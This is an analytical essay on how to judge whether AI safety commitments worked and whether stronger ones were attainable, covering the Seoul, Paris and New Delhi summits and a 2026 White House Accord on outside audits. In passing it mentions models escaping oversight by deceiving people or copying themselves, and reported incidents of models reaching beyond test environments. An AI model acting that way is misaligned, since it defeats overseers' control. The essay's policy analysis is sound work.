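When companies sign at different times, researchers can use the later signatories as a comparison group until they sign. The real access figures aren't public, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose that after OpenAI and Anthropic signed their testing agreements in 2024, the average access they gave the government rose from 2 days to 12, while the average for Google, Microsoft and xAI, which had not yet signed, rose from 1 day to 5. The first group gained 10 days and the second gained 4, so the estimated effect of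 the agreements is 6 days. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agreements, which is doubtful if the first two signed early because they already wanted more testing. With only five companies, one unusual launch could also change the estimate.

This approach works less well for the White House commitments because the second group joined only two months after the first, which was too little time for much to change.

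Internal documents can show what a company planned to do before it made a promise. The best evidence would be a launch schedule or testing budget from before anyone proposed the commitment, followed by a revised version that gives the commitment as the reason for the change. Outsiders rarely see such documents, and those that leak or emerge in court may not be typical. Reports of internal remarks are weaker evidence. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6. If the report is accurate, it shows that the government influenced the launch, but not that the June order did.

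Participants can also say publicly why they acted. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). I find this explanation believable because the delay kept OpenAI from selling the model widely, and Altman complained about "the government picking the customers". The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI would have released the model more widely without the request.

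It is much weaker evidence that the voluntary framework worked, because the framework didn't exist yet. OpenAI said it was still helping the administration develop it. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* notes that the export control order against Anthropic had come only two weeks earlier, so OpenAI may have agreed to the request because it feared the same treatment. Anyone who compared launches before and after 2 June could easily mistake the effect of that fear for an effect of the voluntary framework.

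Expert interviews like those Helm and Sprinz used would be a practical way to combine this evidence. Researchers could separately ask officials, company staff and outside testers how many days of access developers would have given without the order, then publish the whole range of answers. These would still be opinions, and company staff might exaggerate what they would have done voluntarily, but large disagreements would show readers how uncertain N is.

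No one appears to have published an estimate of N for any AI safety commitment. In the closest study, Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they had disclosed about their conduct, whatever the reasons for that conduct. For example, twelve of the sixteen companies earned a point for advancing AI safety research, which several had been doing for years before they signed.

Researchers could use the study's 30 indicators to score what the same companies had published before July 2023, and to score comparable companies that never signed. Subtracting the change among non-signatories from the change among signatories would give a first estimate of the pledge's effect. The estimate would still be uncertain because the companies chose whether to sign, but it would exclude work they had done before the pledge.

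## Judging whether a stronger commitment was within reach

An evaluator scoring an agreement's effectiveness has to estimate the best result the parties could have achieved. Critics make a similar estimate, often without saying so, when they call a weak agreement a missed opportunity. Anthropic's chief executive used that phrase about the February 2025 Paris AI summit, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Whether he was right depends on what governments could have signed there instead.

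An opportunity was missed only if four conditions hold:

1. A specific stronger text existed, or somebody could easily have written one.
2. The parties could have accepted it.
3. They had the relevant information at the time.
4. The stronger text would probably have led to a better result.

A text that meets the first three conditions is an attainable alternative. The fourth is needed because parties can sign a tougher text and then ignore it.

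Small doubts about each condition add up. Suppose a stronger text certainly existed, and each of the other three conditions has an 80 percent chance of holding if the ones before it do. The chance that they all hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Even a critic who finds each condition likely should therefore give the whole claim only about even odds.

A graded judgment of whether a stronger commitment was within reach is more informative than a yes or no. The case that it was is strong if the same parties accepted the same term elsewhere at about the same time, and moderate if they accepted something close to it. The case is weak if a party whose consent was essential would have had to reverse its position.

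### Tests for a sound counterfactual

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1991 that anyone who says one event caused another in a single case is also claiming something about what would have happened without the first event. He wanted scholars to state and defend such claims openly. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published a fuller list of tests in 1996, and Jack Levy refined the method in 2008. Four of their tests are especially useful for judging commitments.

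A claim that a stronger commitment was within reach needs a clear antecedent, which is the change the critic imagines. "If the Seoul signatories had published a list of dangerous capabilities by 10 February 2025" is specific enough to test, while "If governments had taken safety seriously in Paris" is too vague.

A scenario in which a stronger commitment was made should change as little of history as possible. Having British officials circulate one more document changes very little, but if a different candidate had won the 2024 American election, so much would have changed that nobody can say what else would have followed.

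**Stated linking principles.** The critic has to explain why the change would have produced the better result. The explanation also has to be compatible with the change. Fearon called this cotenability, a term he took from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone who argues that a strict treaty would have worked because the United States would have enforced it needs to explain why the United States would have joined it.

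A critic's claim that a stronger commitment was within reach should be consistent with known facts. For example, if a third of the companies that signed a similar promise broke it, the critic can't assume that all of them would have kept a tougher one.

Levy also discusses whether later events would have undone the change. For example, a government might have signed a stronger text in January and withdrawn from it in March, so the eventual outcome would have been the same.

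The most common mistake is to imagine changing one clause and assume that everyone would have reacted the same way. For example, the Paris climate agreement's negotiators replaced "shall" with "should". The Americans had said they couldn't accept "shall", so the realistic alternative was an agreement without the United States, or no agreement that day, rather than the same agreement with a binding emissions target and the United States still in it.

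Hindsight bias makes missed opportunities look more obvious than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, with a different ending for each group, and asked everyone how likely each outcome had been. People who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than people who hadn't been told one. This happened even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

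Critics can misjudge an AI safety commitment by relying on evidence that appeared after it was made. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic's investigation of the campaign dates from November 2025, nine months after the Paris summit, so a critic can't use it to show that governments in Paris ignored the evidence. A critic can guard against this mistake by listing the documents the parties could have read on the day they decided, and arguing only from those.

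### How Deborah Larson judged Cold War diplomacy

Deborah Larson's 1997 book *Anatomy of Mistrust* examines agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union might have reached but didn't. She counts an opportunity as missed if there was at least one possible agreement that both sides would have preferred to no agreement, which is close to asking whether their win-sets overlapped. She looks for evidence of what each side's leaders wanted and asks whether a modest change in their conduct would have produced an agreement. In her account, mistrust often led them to dismiss offers that would have benefited them.

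The talks on banning nuclear tests show the kind of evidence this method needs. In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory, to check whether tremors were earthquakes or underground tests. The Americans wanted eight to ten and came down to seven by February. The two sides never agreed on a number, and in the summer of 1963 they agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground.

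The gap of only four inspections doesn't prove that the full ban was a missed opportunity, because these were public negotiating positions. Either side might have been bluffing or unable to move at all. Khrushchev also believed that an American negotiator had hinted that three inspections would be enough, though the negotiator denied it. To judge whether a full ban was within reach, a historian would need records of what each leader privately thought he could accept, and some evidence of whether 67 American senators would have approved a treaty with, say, five inspections.

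Such records can take decades to appear. People judging AI commitments usually have only published texts, leaked drafts and press statements, so they should rarely be as confident as a historian with access to the archives.

### What governments undertook in Seoul

On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which AI risks would be severe without safeguards. They would do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

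The ministers' sentence is much weaker than many accounts of it. "Plan to" belongs beside "intend to" on the second rung of Zhu's ladder of verbs, and an "ambition" of developing proposals is weaker still. A discussion paper would have been enough to meet the commitment. The UK government announced on the same day that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers didn't write that the thresholds would be shared.

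The ministers were more specific about the dangers. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state groups acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They had therefore begun to say what a threshold should measure, but not how much capability was too much or what should happen when a model reached that level.

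Other people supplied some of the missing content before the Paris summit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), published a month after the Seoul meeting, drew on other industries' experience to discuss how regulators and companies should use risk thresholds. That November, the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) organised a conference in California as a "Road to France" event, though it was about the companies' own frameworks.

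The most detailed proposal for governments was *AI risk thresholds*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG). It suggested interim thresholds based on whether a model could help with biological synthesis, copy itself, or alter and improve its own code, combined with an upper limit on training compute. Governments would adopt these by expert consensus and revise them as the science improved. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that in January 2025 the Future Society and its partners also asked the summit for concrete thresholds.

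### What happened in Paris

The AI Action Summit (2025) ended on 11 February with a statement that contains no thresholds and no new date for producing them. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there".

The order of events doesn't support blaming the missing thresholds on the United States and the United Kingdom, which refused to sign the statement. *Leaked*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, printed a draft dated 30 January that already left thresholds out. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that EU delegations discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and that the final version was ready on 4 February, a week before the two countries declined to sign it.

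Neither the UK nor the US publicly gave thresholds as its reason for refusing to sign the declaration. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a British spokesperson saying the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". According to CSIS, the United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral institutions and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. But Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, so his government would probably have resisted strict thresholds too.

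There is better evidence that the French hosts had lost interest. Transformer reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that companies' safety frameworks came up only in sessions that participants hastily organised in hotels away from the main venue. France had also invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, and wanted the meeting to emphasise investment and optimism. None of this shows that France rejected a proposal on thresholds, and possibly no government made one.

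### Could they have agreed on thresholds?

Shared numerical thresholds fail the third condition. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Most agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. But the experts disagreed about how to justify any particular threshold and how many tiers there should be.

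AISI and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also held a panel on the subject at the Paris summit. An OECD post about it, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compares AI with aviation, where the American regulator sets a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Participants doubted that anyone could set a similar number for AI, because the systems are new and there is little data on past incidents. Some replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing its thresholds, which is a good reason to start discussing thresholds for AI but doesn't help determine what the number should be.

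Descriptive thresholds were much more realistic. The ministers had already named the main dangers, and at least one company had published a detailed cyber threshold. Jackson and colleagues quote a 2024 policy from Magic, a small AI developer. Under one part of it, a model would be critical if, with its help, an attacker with three months, $1 million of computing power and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Governments could have started from this threshold and argued about the skill level and the budget.

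A separate statement would have suited such a text better than the main declaration, because it would have needed only the governments that wanted it. Of the declaration's 60 signatories, 38 hadn't signed the Seoul statement, including China, Brazil and South Africa, and any of them could have objected. Of the 27 countries that signed in Seoul, 21 also signed in Paris, as did the European Union. The United Kingdom might well have joined them, since it complained that the declaration didn't address security enough, and its institute was running the panel on thresholds. It also signed separate texts in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so another one would have been a small departure from what happened.

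It is less clear that a separate statement would have changed much. Most of the leading developers are American, and at Seoul the companies had promised to consider their home governments' views on thresholds only "as appropriate". A statement without the American government's support would have had limited influence over them. It might still have given European regulators, who were drafting their code of practice, something to build on. It would also have given outsiders a common standard for comparing company frameworks. The other signatures would have remained even if the American government had later undermined the statement.

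| Stronger text | Case for a missed opportunity | Document that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds in the main declaration, with the United States signing | Weak | American negotiating instructions that accepted thresholds, with a method of measurement that experts supported |
| Descriptive interim thresholds in a separate statement by willing governments | Moderate | A British or South Korean draft of such a statement, or a record of other governments refusing to join |

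The draft of 14 January would also help explain what happened, because President Trump took office six days later. If it contained thresholds, somebody removed them during the change of administration in Washington. If it didn't, France had probably left them out before the new administration had any say. The written comments that EU delegations sent on the drafts could show whether anyone asked for thresholds. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reports cuts to the sections on human rights, jobs and the environment, so the hosts were removing other material that January.

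### What New Delhi did with the idea

India, which had also signed the Seoul statement, hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit (2026). The summit's declaration doesn't mention thresholds or use the word "risk". In the passage on security, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and welcomed nothing firmer than a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices.

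This time the United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the declaration. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) describes it as a sign of a global shift toward voluntary safety measures. The American endorsement suggests what the Trump administration was prepared to sign in early 2026, and it makes it seem even less likely that a stronger Paris text could have won American support.

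Negotiators don't seem to have removed thresholds at the last minute in New Delhi either. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that circulated on 10 February, has the same passage on security as the final version. By then, thresholds had no obvious government sponsor. Jackson and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds of the kind envisaged in Seoul. In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still described work on intolerable risks as an "emerging area".

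The missed opportunity in Paris also looks more significant because governments have repeatedly failed to return to the subject. In February 2025, most of the Seoul signatories could still have treated a statement on thresholds as completing work they had already announced, but a year later they would have had to start again.

### A stronger White House Accord

The signatories of the September 2026 Accord promised to use outside auditors, but they set no deadline and accepted no duty to publish what the auditors found. A stronger clause would have been easy to write:

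> Each company will hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Within 30 days of each audit, it will publish the auditor's name, the systems the auditor examined and the auditor's own summary of the findings.

The companies also knew enough to see why this mattered. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. They knew that a company's own controls could fail, and that outsiders would want to know whether anyone had checked the fixes.

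It is harder to judge whether the companies would have signed a stronger commitment. Their earlier promises are useful evidence, because a company that has already accepted a similar duty has shown that it can tolerate one.

| Company | Publish safety evaluations (White House, 2023) | Publish a safety framework by a set date (Seoul) | Safety chapter of the European code (by August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
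| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No, it refused to sign |

All six had accepted the Seoul promise, which required them to publish by a deadline. Nvidia's acceptance is weaker evidence than the others', because the governments added the company to the list only three days before the deadline.

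State law provides less evidence. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments for new models and to state how far outside evaluators took part. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, so it had accepted those terms voluntarily. A company that only obeys the law has shown just that it can comply. Letters from the signatories supporting or opposing Illinois's law on yearly independent audits would be more informative, because that law covers the same subject as the missing clause.

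### A deadline was within reach

There is a strong case that a deadline was within reach. Only nine weeks later, the same parties agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, and nothing in between seems to have made a deadline much easier for them to accept. The White House evidently had no objection in principle to setting dates.

The opportunity was small, however, because the later agreement supplied most of what was missing. A date in the original text would have let outsiders start asking about auditors in October, and a signatory would have found it harder to disown than a date in a separate announcement. The verdict would be weaker if, in an email from September, one of the six had refused to sign a text with a deadline, because that would suggest the companies needed those nine weeks to persuade that company.

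### Published audits would have been harder to get

The companies' earlier promises to publish mostly covered documents they wrote themselves, whereas a company can't choose the conclusions of an auditor's summary. By the time of the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had gone furthest by pledging to give evaluators employee-level access, but their pledges didn't specify how much the evaluators could publish. Neither pledge shows that Meta, Nvidia or xAI would have accepted the same thing.

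Meta and xAI seem the most likely to have refused. Meta had rejected the European code a year earlier. xAI had been six months late with its full Seoul framework, which suggests that it might have signed the clause and then been slow to comply. That would have made the second condition easier to meet and the fourth harder.

The White House also had to agree. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as "deliberately light-touch" and reports that President Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks treated the Accord as a finished job, while Amodei stressed that it was only "a start". The Hindustan Times reports that Mark Zuckerberg also called it a starting point for industry standards. Calling a text a start commits a company to nothing, so these remarks show only that at least two signatories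 expected to do more later, not that either would have accepted published audits in September.

A critic also has to consider how the companies would have reacted to a stronger clause. A company that had to publish its auditor's summary might have hired a more lenient auditor, or limited the audit to systems it knew were in good order. The auditor might have written more cautiously for the public than for a board committee. If one company had withdrawn because of the clause, the president would have lost the appearance of a united industry, and he might have dropped the clause to restore it.

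The companies could have avoided most of these problems by promising to publish only the auditor's name, the dates of the audit and a list of the systems it covered. Outsiders could then have seen whether an audit had taken place and whether it was broad enough to be meaningful, and the companies would not have had to reveal embarrassing findings. Each of the six had already agreed to publish a whole safety framework, which is more demanding.

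| Added clause | Case for a missed opportunity | Document that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A date for hiring the auditor | Strong, though the gain was small | A message from September in which a signatory refused any date |
| The auditor's name, the dates and the systems covered | Moderate | A draft of the Accord from which someone removed such a clause, with the reason |
| The auditor's own summary of findings, from all six companies | Weak | Audit contracts showing that Meta, Nvidia and xAI had already agreed to let their auditors publish |

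Anthropic and OpenAI could have promised more without the other four companies by attaching a short joint statement to the Accord. Both have since let outside evaluators publish some findings, under terms each negotiated separately. A joint statement in September could have committed them to the same rules on redactions and publication dates, and put some pressure on Google to match them. The case that such a statement was within reach is moderate. Drafts of the two companies' contracts with METR would be the best evidence of how close their positions were at the time.
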